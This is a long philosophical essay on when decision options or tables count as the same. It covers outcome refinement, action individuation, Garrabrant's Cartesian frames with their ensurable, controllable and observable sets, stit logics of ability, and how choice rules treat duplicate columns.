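The parent thinks it equally good for either child to have the treat. If we replace each outcome with how good it is, as in the snack example, all four entries are the same and the rows merge. Yet many parents would much rather toss the coin, because it gives each child a chance.

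In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one to be polite. If an outcome includes only which fruit the guest eats, these preferences form a cycle.

A natural reply to both cases is that the outcomes were described too coarsely. Ann winning the treat in a fair draw is a different outcome from Ann being given it, and eating a small apple is different from eating a small apple so that the host can have the big one. Then the parent's two rows differ even in the "heads" column, and the guest's preferences are no longer circular. The cases are no longer counterexamples to Premise 1, because the outcomes now include what the parent and the guest care about.

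The reply has a drawback in Sen's case, because an outcome that mentions the fruit the guest turned down depends on which other options the guest had. Ordinarily, one can delete a row from a frame and leave the other entries as they are. If we delete the row for the big apple here, taking the small one is no longer polite, and the modeller has to rewrite the small apple's entry.

A more general worry is that this kind of reply could be given for any difference between options. Suppose the order of lacing boots matters too, and every outcome should record which option the agent took. To treat both sides alike, let it also record the environment state. Then no two cells in a table have the same entry, so no table has duplicates. Two non-empty frames can't be isomorphic unless they are identical, because matching cells would have to contain the same option and the same environment state. The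 walk-and-bears table would no longer match its French version, since one has "walk" in its entries and the other has "marcher". Outcome equivalence would then be identity, which is the relation we were trying to loosen.

### What could limit refinement

The philosopher John Broome raised a parallel worry about preferences in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs the argument. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look irrational because they are circular. Maurice replies that there are two ways to stay at home: staying home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. He therefore ranks four outcomes, from best to worst: home rather than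 Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home rather than mountaineering.

Maurice's reply is quite sensible, but if we always allow replies of this kind, anybody can explain away any circle by splitting an outcome. The requirement that preferences not be circular would then rule out nothing. Broome considers two ways to prevent this:

- *Restrict which outcomes are different.* Two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them.
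- *Restrict preferences between them.* We may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires indifference between outcomes that don't differ in a way that justifies a preference.

Either restriction would do for Broome's purposes, but the choice between them matters for ours. Presumably nothing makes it rational to prefer lacing the left boot first. If we restrict which outcomes count as different, the two ways of lacing have the same outcomes and their rows merge. If we restrict preferences instead, the rows stay separate and the agent has to be indifferent between them. The step from premise 3 to the conclusion is therefore open to doubt, because one can agree that two options differ in nothing that matters and still count them as two equally good options. The extra copy can do harm, depending on what else we do with the model, because some rules of choice give different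 results when the number of duplicates changes.

Both of Broome's restrictions require a standard for which preferences are rational. Many decision theorists would rather avoid such a standard, because they accept any preferences that are consistent with each other. James Dreier, whose proposal Mamou also discusses, distinguishes options by what the agent cares about. Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home if he cares about how mountaineering compares with the alternative he turned down, but not if he failed to notice that his preferences were circular. To find out which is true, we can ask whether he would prefer home-rather-than-Rome to mountaineering, a choice he could never face.

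Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. But the distinction that matters to her is between two ways of going to Rome, and nothing in her story suggests that she prefers home-rather-than-Rome to mountaineering, so she may fail the test.

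Mamou himself thinks that decision theory doesn't have to settle which descriptions are legitimate. Whoever writes down a decision problem implicitly claims that the description includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook bet on the colour of a ball, for example, someone who lists only the monetary payoffs assumes that the agent doesn't also enjoy looking at a red ball. Decision theory applies once the problem has been described. Mamou thinks we need a separate theory of which descriptions are good, but he doesn't supply one.

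If this is right, premise 1 is an assumption that each modeller makes about a particular table, and no one can defend it for all tables at once. On this reading, which I find the most plausible, the argument shows that if the outcomes include everything that matters, duplicates don't differ in any way that matters. It can't persuade someone who thinks that two options really are different, because they will just ask for more detailed outcomes.

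The assumption that options with the same outcomes are the same option still implies that some common choices are inconsistent. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Mamou discusses, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most participants prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the choice is between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies, most prefer the gamble. If the outcomes are the numbers of survivors, the two certain programmes have the same row in the table and so do the two gambles, so the participants are inconsistent. To defend them, one would have to claim that 200 people being saved and 400 dying becomes a different outcome when it is worded differently. Few people would list it as two outcomes after seeing the descriptions side by side.

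Even in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which gives consistent answers at coarse and fine levels of detail, we still have to choose a level. In this theory, the value of a coarse description is the average of the values of its finer versions, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if staying at home is worth 8 to Maurice when he doesn't look like a coward and 2 when he does, and both are equally likely given that he stays at home, then staying at home is worth 5. But as Mamou points out, this doesn't tell us which description fits the choice Maurice faces. If he has just turned down a mountaineering trip, he is choosing something worth 2, and the average of 5 is irrelevant. A frame also doesn't contain the probabilities needed to calculate the average.

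Adding detail to outcomes also creates problems. Savage's theory, for instance, assumes that for every consequence, some act has that consequence in every state. This is already hard to accept for "a six-egg omelette", and it makes little sense for "stayed at home after refusing to go mountaineering" in a state where nobody proposed mountaineering. Frames don't need this assumption, so their outcomes can be very detailed.

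But even in a frame, more detail can change what the agent appears to be able to do. In an example from *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an AI has to say whether a number is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can also say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking, or waste energy on purpose and then say one or the other. If the outcomes record the heat, these are six different options. If they don't, wasting energy makes no difference and only four remain.

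These four cover every way of answering, including one that combines the two thoughtless answers by saying "prime" when the number is prime and "not prime" when it isn't. In the table with heat, no option has the same outcomes as that combination, because the AI can't always be right without heating up. Garrabrant counts an agent as observing something only if it can combine its options in this way, so the AI observes whether the number is prime only in the less detailed table. A modeller who includes heat in case it matters therefore reaches a different conclusion about what the AI can observe.

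Savage didn't have a rule for choosing the level of detail either. He thought that simplifying a problem enough to analyse it took judgement and experience, and that nobody could state complete and precise principles for doing it. But he added that people agree about it fairly well in practice.

### Environment states that the table leaves out

Premise 2 depends on the columns just as premise 1 depends on the entries. A new column can separate options that used to be duplicates, as happened with the two walkers once rain had washed away the tracks.

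Savage's main example involves someone making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook can break a sixth straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to inspect it, or throw it away. If the cook is sure that the egg is good and doesn't mind washing a saucer, the bowl and the saucer are duplicate options, because both lead to a six-egg omelette. They are no longer duplicates if the decision table also has a column for a rotten egg. In that column, the saucer leads to a five-egg omelette, while the bowl leads to no omelette and five wasted eggs.

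A cook might also not know what an option would do in a given state. Savage imagines one who isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. He recommends treating this as further uncertainty about the world, which gives four states: the egg is good or rotten, and one rotten egg does or does not spoil the omelette. He thinks this solution obviously works in general. It protects premise 2, because any effect an option could have will appear in its row once we add enough columns.

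The trouble is again that one can go too far. *A Note on States and Acts* describes a construction whose states are all the possible assignments of consequences to actions. For two actions, owning something or not owning it, and two consequences, 100 or 0, the table looks like this:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **own** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **don't own** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

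If every assignment of consequences to actions counts as a state, n actions and k consequences give kⁿ states. Savage's omelette problem has three actions and six consequences, so it would have 6³ = 216 states, including one in which throwing the egg away produces a six-egg omelette. As long as there are at least two consequences, any two actions have different consequences in some state, so no two actions are duplicates, however coarse the consequences are.

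A modeller who merges two options is partly claiming that they have the same outcome in every environment state worth including. This seems safe enough for the two ways of lacing boots, but it would be false if the outcomes included money and a superstitious neighbour might be watching, ready to give £100 to anyone who laces the left boot first. Some environments respond to even less visible features of an agent, such as how it arrives at its decision.

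Merging also discards information we may need later. Suppose we merge the two boot-lacing rows and only then hear about the neighbour. The new column needs an entry for "walk", but whether walking earns £100 depends on a detail that the merged row no longer contains. We would have to split the row again before we could fill in the column. A modeller who expects to add columns should therefore keep the original table, even if the merged one is more convenient for the current problem.

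### Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler

Philosophers of action have long disputed a question that sounds like this one. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, traces the dispute to an example by Elizabeth Anscombe. A man moves his arm, operates a pump, refills a house's water supply and thereby poisons the people who live there. The question is whether he performs four actions or one. Anscombe says one, because in these circumstances moving his arm just is operating the pump, refilling the water supply and poisoning the household.

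In Donald Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is at home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. Alvin Goldman counts several actions because, as Maher explains in *Action individuation*, he takes an action to be an agent's exemplifying a property at a time, and flipping a switch is a different property from alerting a prowler.

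How many actions a person has performed can have practical consequences. Pfeifer quotes Monroe Beardsley on a woman who shot her boyfriend outside a bar. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. If having the weapon and having it with that intent are one action, it is hard to see how each could deserve its own punishment.

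As a frame, Davidson's example looks like this:

| | nobody outside | prowler outside |
|---|---|---|
| **flip the switch** | light on | light on, prowler alerted |
| **leave it alone** | light off | light off, prowler unaware |

The table has no row for alerting the prowler. In the right-hand column, flipping the switch amounts to alerting him, which fits well with Anscombe's phrase "in these circumstances". But the table doesn't refute Goldman, who could accept it and add that someone who chooses the top row while a prowler is outside performs several actions. The rows of a frame are alternatives, so choosing one rules out the others, whereas Davidson flips the switch and alerts the prowler at the same time. Merging duplicate rows has no bearing on whether he performs one action or several, because flipping and alerting were never two rows.

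Goldman's objections to Davidson also concern relations that a frame leaves out. Davidson's moving his hand caused the room to light up, but it seems false that his alerting the prowler did. He also alerted the prowler by flipping the switch, but not the other way around. Goldman argues that if the two were the same action, this relation would have to hold in both directions. A frame specifies only the outcome of each option in each environment state, so it doesn't record what happened by means of what.

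The two debates are more alike on the question of detail. One complaint about Goldman's view is that it produces too many actions. For example, moving one's hand and moving it swiftly are different actions on this view, and Maher reports that many find this counterintuitive. In a frame, these couldn't be separate rows, because anyone who moves a hand swiftly also moves it. The alternatives would be moving it swiftly and moving it slowly, and "moving it" would be the set containing both. If the outcomes don't include speed, the two alternatives are duplicates.

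Davidson's test for whether two events are identical is similar to the test for duplicates. He proposes that two events are one and the same exactly when everything that causes one also causes the other, and they share all their effects. But he compares events that actually happen and counts all their effects, while the test for duplicates covers environment states that never come about, counts only the outcomes the modeller has listed, and ignores causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who moves her head, either to agree with someone or to shake an insect off her ear. The two movements would have different causes, so Davidson would count them as different events. If the outcomes mention only where her head ends up, the two options are duplicates.

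Maher thinks that both sides pay too much attention to causes and effects. He proposes distinguishing actions by what they permit and require people to do. When a baseball player hits a pitch, he may and should run to first base, and the other team should try to get him out. If it weren't his turn to bat, he could swing in the same way and send the ball to the same place, but this wouldn't be a hit. In a frame that records only where the ball lands, the column where it is his turn and the column where it isn't would be duplicates. To distinguish them, the modeller would have to include in the outcomes what the players may do next.

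## What an agent can ensure, control and observe

If outcome-equivalent frames describe the same situation, they should at least agree about what the agent can do in it. Garrabrant describes what an agent can do in terms of sets of outcomes. A set S of outcomes amounts to a property that the outcome may have, such as "the person has an umbrella". In a frame (A, E, ·) over W, the set S is

- *ensurable* if some option a has a·e in S for every environment state e, so that at least one row lies entirely inside S;
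- *preventable* if some option a has a·e outside S for every e, so that at least one row lies entirely outside S;
- *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable;
- *observable* if for any two options a₀ and a₁ there is an option a that copies a₀ inside S and a₁ outside it. In symbols, a·e = a₀·e whenever a·e is in S, and a·e = a₁·e whenever a·e is not in S.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents controllable sets as the counterpart of an agent's outputs and observable sets as the counterpart of its inputs. One advantage is that we don't have to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says, because both count if she can control both.

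### Three umbrella tables

Garrabrant's running example is a person who may or may not carry an umbrella. In the first version she decides without knowing the weather. The outcome "ur" means that she has an umbrella and it rains, "ns" means that she has none and it is sunny, and so on:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |

She can ensure {ur, us} by taking the umbrella and {nr, ns} by leaving it at home. She can also ensure any larger set that contains one of these, so there are seven ensurable sets. Only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} are controllable, because they are the only ones she can also prevent. For example, she can't prevent {ur, us, nr}, because that would take a row containing only ns.

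The empty set and W are observable in every frame, since copying a₀ or a₁ everywhere is enough. No other set is observable in this table. To observe rain, the set {ur, nr}, she would need an option that copies "umbrella" when it rains and "no umbrella" when it is sunny, but the table has no such row (ur, ns).

In the second version she sees the weather first, which adds two rows:

| | rain | sun |
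|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |
| **umbrella only if rain** | ur | ns |
| **umbrella only if sun** | nr | us |

Six sets contain exactly two outcomes. Four of them are now controllable, one for each row. The other two, {ur, nr} (rain) and {us, ns} (sun), are observable because, for any two rows, some row has the first one's entry under "rain" and the second one's entry under "sun".

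She can ensure {ur, us} and she can ensure {ur, ns}, but she can't ensure their overlap {ur}, because she can't make it rain. So an agent who can ensure each of two things can't always ensure both at once.

The third version adds a column in which a meteor hits the earth before she is born:

| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us | m |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns | m |
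| **umbrella only if rain** | ur | ns | m |
| **umbrella only if sun** | nr | us | m |

Every row now contains m. Every ensurable set must therefore contain m and no preventable set can contain it, so nothing is controllable. She can still ensure {ur, us, m}, meaning that she has an umbrella unless there is a meteor. Garrabrant mentions that one could treat ensurable sets as the outputs instead, which avoids the odd result that an agent whose existence is uncertain has no outputs. Another remedy is to assume that there is no meteor, which deletes the last column and restores her four controllable sets.

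The observable sets in the third table are the eight unions of rain, sun and {m}, so she counts as observing a meteor that struck before her birth. The definition requires only an option that matches one row if there is a meteor and another row if there isn't. All rows are the same in the meteor column, so every option already matches every row there.

An agent can also lack control when it has some influence over every outcome. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, gives a deliberately unnatural example in which the agent is the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets either melt or don't. The climate is hot if the atmosphere traps sunlight and the ice melts, neutral if only one of these happens, and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure a neutral or hot climate by trapping sunlight, and it can prevent a hot climate by not trapping it, but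 it can't both ensure and prevent the same thing. If the outcomes recorded sunlight and ice separately, the table would look like the first umbrella table, and the atmosphere would control whether sunlight is trapped.

Adding options never reduces what an agent can ensure or prevent, since the old rows are still there, but it can make a set observable or stop it from being observable. Suppose the person can only carry the umbrella. With one option, a₀ and a₁ are always the same row, so every set is observable, including rain. If she can also leave the umbrella at home, rain stops being observable, because she can't yet make her choice depend on the weather. Adding the two conditional options makes rain observable again.

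### Equivalent frames agree on all of this

Suppose there is a morphism (g, h) from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆), and the option a ensures S in C. Then for every environment state f of D

g(a)⋆f = a·h(f),

and the right-hand side is in S. The option g(a) therefore ensures S in D. As Garrabrant (2020) shows in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, everything that C's agent can ensure, D's agent can ensure too, which is his reason for reading a morphism from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong. Outcome-equivalent frames have morphisms in both directions, so they have the same ensurable sets. Preventing S is the same as ensuring everything outside S, so they also have the same preventable sets and the same controllable ones.

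Two agents can observe different sets even when there are morphisms in both directions between their frames. This is true of the driver with two roads, seaside (1, 5, 7) and highway (5, 5, 5), and the frame with a single cell containing 5. Both agents can ensure exactly the sets that contain 5. The agent with the single cell observes every set, because it has only one option. The driver doesn't observe {5}, because she would need a road that copies the seaside road when its own outcome is 5 and the highway otherwise. No road can do this when it rains, since the seaside road then leads to 1 and the highway to 5. A road that led to 5 would have to copy the seaside road and lead to 1, while a road that led anywhere else would have to copy the highway and lead to 5.

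Outcome equivalence also requires that going from one frame to the other and back only swaps duplicates, and Garrabrant's proof uses this requirement. Let (g₀, h₀) go from C to D and (g₁, h₁) from D to C, let S be observable in C, and take any two options b₀ and b₁ of D. Let a₀ = g₁(b₀) and a₁ = g₁(b₁). Because S is observable in C, some option a of C copies a₀ inside S and a₁ outside it. Let b = g₀(a). Then b⋆f = a·h₀(f) for every f. Also, b₀⋆f = a₀·h₀(f), because the round trip takes b₀ to itself or a duplicate, and similarly b₁⋆f = a₁·h₀(f). If b⋆f is in S, then a·h₀(f) is in S, so b⋆f = a·h₀(f) = a₀·h₀(f) = b₀⋆f. If b⋆f is outside S, the same steps show that b⋆f = b₁⋆f. So b copies b₀ inside S and b₁ outside it, and S is observable in D.

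### Nothing is both controllable and observable

If S is observable, then every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it, which is why the driver has trouble with the rule about 5. Suppose instead that some column e has a₀·e in S and a₁·e outside S. Since S is observable, some option a copies a₁ inside S and a₀ outside it. If a·e is in S, then a·e = a₁·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, then a·e = a₀·e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory. Shah compares the rule about 5 to the sentence "this sentence is false".

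Suppose S is controllable, so that one option ensures it and another prevents it. Every column then has an entry inside S and an entry outside it, so S can't be observable if there is at least one column. This is the incompatibility theorem: *if E is not empty, no set is both controllable and observable*. If E is empty but there are options, every set is both, because the definitions then require nothing of the rows. If there are no options, no set is controllable, so no set is both, whether or not E is empty.

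A one-sided version also holds. If S is observable and the agent can merely ensure it, then the row inside S meets every column, so every column lies inside S. The agent can therefore ensure an observable property only if that property was bound to hold anyway.

In Garrabrant's sense, an agent can observe a property if it can make its choice depend on that property in every possible way. The person with the umbrella can't observe whether she is carrying it, because she can't follow the rule "carry it if and only if you aren't carrying it." She can still look down and see whether she is holding it, so the theorem sounds false if "observe" means "see."

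This explains two results that seem backwards. A bystander, whose frame has a single row, observes everything, because its only option trivially follows every conditional rule. An all-powerful agent, whose frame has a single column containing all of W, observes only the empty set and W, because it could always use its control to falsify whatever it was trying to condition on.

For a property to be observable, the environment must settle it and the agent must have all the conditional options. In the first umbrella table, the "rain" column lies inside {ur, nr} and the "sun" column lies outside it, so the environment alone determines whether it rains, yet rain isn't observable. Garrabrant's second definition combines both requirements. S is observable exactly when the frame is outcome equivalent to the product of a frame with all its outcomes inside S and a frame with all its outcomes outside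 S. The second umbrella table is the product of the frame for a rainy day, with the outcomes ur and nr, and the frame for a sunny day, with us and ns. A person who observes the rain is in effect two people, one who decides for rainy days and one who decides for sunny days. Each has two options, so the product has four.

In the sum of two frames, a supervisor chooses which of two robots to control. The supervisor can ensure an outcome exactly when at least one of the robots can, with an exception for frames that have neither options nor environment states. Garrabrant at first claimed the same about control, but withdrew the claim after a reader, Ramana Kumar, found a counterexample. For example, if the mining robot can ensure that an alarm sounds but not that it stays silent, and the drilling robot can do only the opposite, then neither robot controls the alarm, but the supervisor does, because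 it can choose either robot.

### Same powers, different tables

Since equivalent frames agree on what the agent can ensure, one might hope that the converse also holds. Then we could compare two agents simply by listing what each can ensure. The following two tables show that we can't. In each of them the outcome is x if the agent matches the environment and y if it doesn't:

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
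| **1** | x | y |
| **2** | y | x |

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | x | y | y |
| **2** | y | x | y |
| **3** | y | y | x |

Here W = {x, y}. Every row of both tables contains x and y, so the agent can ensure only W. Every column also contains both, so the same is true of the environment in the transposed tables. Nothing is controllable in either table, and only the empty set and W are observable. The tables therefore agree on all four notions. But they are not outcome equivalent, because neither has duplicates and they have different numbers of rows.

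The difference matters when the agent may choose at random. If it picks each row of the smaller table with probability 1/2, the outcome is x with probability 1/2 in every column. In the larger table, picking each row with probability 1/3 guarantees x with probability 1/3. The agent can't guarantee more, because the three probabilities add up to 1. At least one row therefore has a probability of 1/3 or less, and the environment may be in the state that matches that row. These guarantees assume that the environment's state doesn't depend on the random draw. An agent that wants x should therefore prefer the smaller table. An agent that wants y should prefer the larger one, where it can guarantee y with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2.

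There are no morphisms between the two tables in either direction, so neither agent is at least as strong as the other in Garrabrant's sense, even though they can ensure the same things. A morphism from the smaller table to the larger one would map the larger table's three environment states to the smaller table's two, so at least two of them would map to the same state. The row that matches this state would then become a row with at least two x's, which the larger table doesn't contain. A morphism in the other direction would map the smaller table's two environment states to at most two of the larger table's three. The row that matches a state left out would then become (y, y), which the smaller table doesn't contain.

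Game theorists and logicians represent ensurable sets with an *effectivity function*, which assigns to every group of players the sets of outcomes that the group can force by acting together, whatever the others do. The logician Marc Pauly used this function to build his coalition logic, which has formulas for the claim that a given group can ensure a given statement. A frame has two players, the agent and the environment. If the agent can force S and the environment can force T, then S and T must overlap, because the agent's row and the environment's column meet in a cell whose outcome belongs to both sets. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) similarly treats ability as a single operator that is *monotonic*, meaning that someone who can ensure a statement can also ensure whatever follows from it.

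The two matching tables have the same effectivity function. Alone, neither side can force anything beyond W, and together they can bring about either x or y. Having the same powers is therefore a coarser relation than outcome equivalence. It holds for every pair of outcome-equivalent frames and for some pairs that are not outcome-equivalent.

The logician Johan van Benthem has asked when two games are the same, and he thinks the answer depends on how much detail one wants to keep. One of his examples comes from the distributive law of propositional logic, and we can retell it with food. In the first game, Ann either orders pizza or lets Bob choose between quiche and rice. In the second, Bob first decides whether the menu will be pizza and quiche or pizza and rice, and Ann then picks a dish from the menu. The first game has two rows:

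| | Bob prefers quiche | Bob prefers rice |
|---|---|---|
| **order pizza** | pizza | pizza |
| **let Bob choose** | quiche | rice |

In the second game Ann can respond to the menu, so there are four:

| | pizza or quiche | pizza or rice |
|---|---|---|
| **pizza from either** | pizza | pizza |
| **pizza, otherwise rice** | pizza | rice |
| **quiche, otherwise pizza** | quiche | pizza |
| **never pizza** | quiche | rice |

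Ann can force {pizza} and {quiche, rice} in both games. The two middle rows of the second table only let her force sets that contain pizza, and she can already force those by ordering pizza. Bob can force {pizza, quiche} and {pizza, rice} in both games. So both players have the same powers in the two games, even though the tables aren't outcome equivalent.

If Ann likes rice best and quiche least, she would rather play the second game. There she can choose "pizza, otherwise rice", which always leads to one of those two dishes. In the first game she can only get rice by risking quiche. A list of what Ann can force leaves out this difference, because it records which dishes are possible in each row but not which of Bob's choices leads to each dish. Outcome equivalence keeps that information, so it seems the better standard of sameness for anyone who will later add preferences to the model.

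### Can she open the safe?

A safe has a four-digit code, and someone who doesn't know the code has one attempt to open it. If the only outcomes are "open" and "shut", her table has a row for each of the 10,000 codes she could enter and a column for each of the 10,000 codes the safe might have. This is a matching table, with "open" on the diagonal and "shut" everywhere else. No row ensures that the safe opens, but by picking a code uniformly at random she can guarantee that it opens with probability 1/10,000.

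Now suppose the modeller fixes the code at its actual value, say 4071. The table then has one column. One row has the entry "open", and the other 9,999 all have the entry "shut", so they merge into one. The collapse has two rows, "open" and "shut", and the person controls whether the safe opens.

Both tables describe the same person in front of the same keypad, but the answer to "Can she open the safe?" depends on which columns we include. The word "can" has the same ambiguity in ordinary speech. Nothing stops her from pressing 4, 0, 7 and 1, so in one sense she can open the safe, but she doesn't know what to press, so in another sense she can't.

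*Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021) calls these the causal and the epistemic sense of ability. Its example is someone who has to pick a card from a face-down deck. She has the causal ability to pick the queen of diamonds, because she could pick that card, but she lacks the epistemic ability. *Ability and knowledge* (Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues, 2025) adds that someone can know that she is able to guarantee a result without knowing how. The person at the safe, for example, knows that one of the 10,000 codes opens it, but not which one.

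Garrabrant often lets the columns represent the agent's uncertainty. The large table is then the right one for somebody who doesn't know the safe's code, and "ensurable" has the epistemic sense. But this reading doesn't let us tell ignorance apart from a lack of causal ability. Suppose a machine draws its code at random after the person has typed hers. Its table has the same 10,000 rows and columns as the safe's, with identical entries. The person at the safe lacks only knowledge of the code, but the person at the machine also lacks the causal ability to ensure a match. Nothing she could learn before typing would help, because the right code doesn't exist yet.

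### Knowing how, and types of action

Epistemic ability has been a problem for logics of action too. One family of these, *stit theory* (short for "seeing to it that"), represents time as a tree of moments that branches towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree, and an action at a moment is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent acts that way. An agent sees to it that a statement holds if it holds in every history in her action, and she has the ability to do so if such an action is available. This resembles ensurability, with actions in place of rows. It also gives the right answer in the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example of a poor darts player who hits the bull's-eye by luck. The player's throw left open histories in which he misses, so the hit doesn't prove that he had the ability.

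Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, argue that this isn't enough to express epistemic ability. In two of their examples, which Duijf and colleagues set out in detail, one person puts a coin on a table heads up or tails up, and another then bets on which side is up. The bettor has seen the coin only in the first example, and only there does he have the epistemic ability to win.

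The two obvious ways to express this combine ability with knowledge, but neither distinguishes the examples. The first is that he *knows that some available action wins*. This is true in both examples, because he knows that one of the two bets is correct even when he can't see the coin. The second is that *some available action is one he would know to be winning*. In Horty and Pacuit's models this is false in both examples, even when he has seen the coin. They assume that an agent knows nothing about the present moment beyond what is already settled, and which bet he is placing isn't settled until he places it.

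Horty and Pacuit solve this by adding action types. In stit theory, betting heads when the coin shows heads and betting heads when it shows tails are different actions, since they involve different histories. Horty and Pacuit give both the type "bet heads". *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) notes that actions of one type may lead to different outcomes at different moments. An agent has the epistemic ability to win if some type of action wins at every moment he can't tell apart from the actual one. An agent who has seen that the coin shows heads has this ability, because he can bet heads, but one who hasn't seen the coin lacks it, because each type wins at one moment and loses at the other.

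A frame can also distinguish the two examples. If the second person hasn't seen the coin, his table is the 2×2 matching table with "win" for x, and he can't ensure a win. If he has seen it, he also has the conditional option of betting on whichever side is up, which wins in both columns. But this works because the modeller has made "bet heads" one row across both columns, and so has already decided that betting heads on a coin that shows heads is the same option as betting heads on a coin that shows tails. Each row of a frame therefore serves as an action type. Horty and Pacuit even require that situations an agent can't tell apart offer the same types of action, which in a frame means that every row has an entry in every column.

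We can't tell from outcomes alone which rows of two tables represent the same action. Suppose someone bets on a coin, and we make one table for when it shows heads and another for when it shows tails. Each table has a single column and a row for each bet. In the first, betting heads wins and betting tails loses, and in the second the results are reversed. Each table has one winning row and one losing row, so the two are outcome equivalent. To combine them into a table for someone who hasn't seen the coin, we need to know that the winning row in the first and the losing row in the second are the same bet. If we match the rows by their outcomes instead, the combined table has a row that wins in both columns, and we would wrongly conclude that this person can be sure of winning without looking.

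The safe has the same structure on a larger scale. Each of the 10,000 codes has its own single-column table, and all of these tables collapse to the same one, in which the person can choose between "open" and "shut". To recover the large table, we would need to know which row in each single-column table stands for entering 4071. As with the boots and the superstitious neighbour, merging duplicate rows before combining the tables loses this information. In the full table, duplicate rows lead to the same outcome in every situation the person considers possible, so merging them can't give her an ability she doesn't have.

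Duijf and colleagues reply to Horty and Pacuit that logic doesn't need action types. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) had already treated Horty and Pacuit's puzzles without them. Duijf and colleagues reject the assumption that an agent can know only what is already settled, because it implies that nobody ever knows anything about the action they are performing. Without this assumption, the bettor who has seen the coin can know that he is placing a winning bet, and the second of the two formulas gives the right answer in both examples. Duijf and colleagues also prove that every model with action types has a counterpart without them in which an agent knowingly sees to something exactly when the agent does so in the original model.

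But constructing the counterpart requires the types. In it, an agent can't tell two possibilities apart if he couldn't tell them apart before *and* his action has the same type in both. The bettor who hasn't seen the coin can't tell betting heads when the coin shows heads from betting heads when it shows tails. He can tell it from betting tails when the coin shows tails, although that bet also wins. The information that two bets have the same type is now in the description of what the agent can't distinguish, rather than in a label. Either way, the model needs information about how options in different situations correspond, which a list of the outcomes available in each situation doesn't contain.

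## Which rules of choice ignore duplicates

To get advice from a frame, we have to add a utility for each outcome and a rule for choosing between rows. If two outcome-equivalent frames describe the same situation, a rule should give the same advice for both, but only some well-known rules do.

### The driver and two extra sunny columns

The driver with two roads is a convenient test, because the entries of her table are already utilities. Suppose a second modeller divides sunny days by whether the wind is northerly, southerly or westerly, which makes no difference to how much she enjoys either road:

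| | rain | cloud | sun, north wind | sun, south wind | sun, west wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last three columns are duplicates, so this table is outcome equivalent to the original. Now apply three rules for someone who has no idea how likely each column is:

- *Equal weighting*, also called the Laplace rule, treats all columns as equally likely and picks the row with the highest average. It rests on the *principle of insufficient reason*, which tells us to consider possibilities equally likely if we have no reason to think otherwise.
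- *Maximin* picks the row whose worst entry is highest.
- *Minimax regret* first computes the regret of each cell, which is how far its entry falls short of the best entry in the same column. It then picks the row whose largest regret is smallest.

| | one sunny column | three sunny columns |
|---|---|---|
| **average** | seaside 4.33, highway 5 | seaside 5.4, highway 5 |
| **worst entry** | seaside 1, highway 5 | seaside 1, highway 5 |
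| **largest regret** | seaside 4, highway 2 | seaside 4, highway 2 |

Equal weighting favours the highway in the original table and the seaside in the longer one. With only one extra sunny column, the roads would tie at 5. The other two rules favour the highway in both tables, because a copied column doesn't change a road's worst entry or largest regret, but it counts again in an average.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that also ignores copies. It scores each row by α times its best entry plus (1 − α) times its worst, where α represents optimism and lies between 0 and 1. The seaside road scores 1 + 6α and the highway scores 5, so the driver should take the seaside road if α is above 2/3, however many sunny columns there are.

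### Column duplication as an axiom

In the 1950s, several people studied which rules satisfy which general conditions. Milnor (1951) took an axiomatic approach in *Games Against Nature*, and the version he published in 1954 includes an axiom of *column duplication*, under which adding a copy of a column doesn't change the ranking of the rows. Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule satisfy it, while equal weighting doesn't. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz had characterised his own rule before Milnor's paper appeared and credited his axioms to Herman Chernoff.

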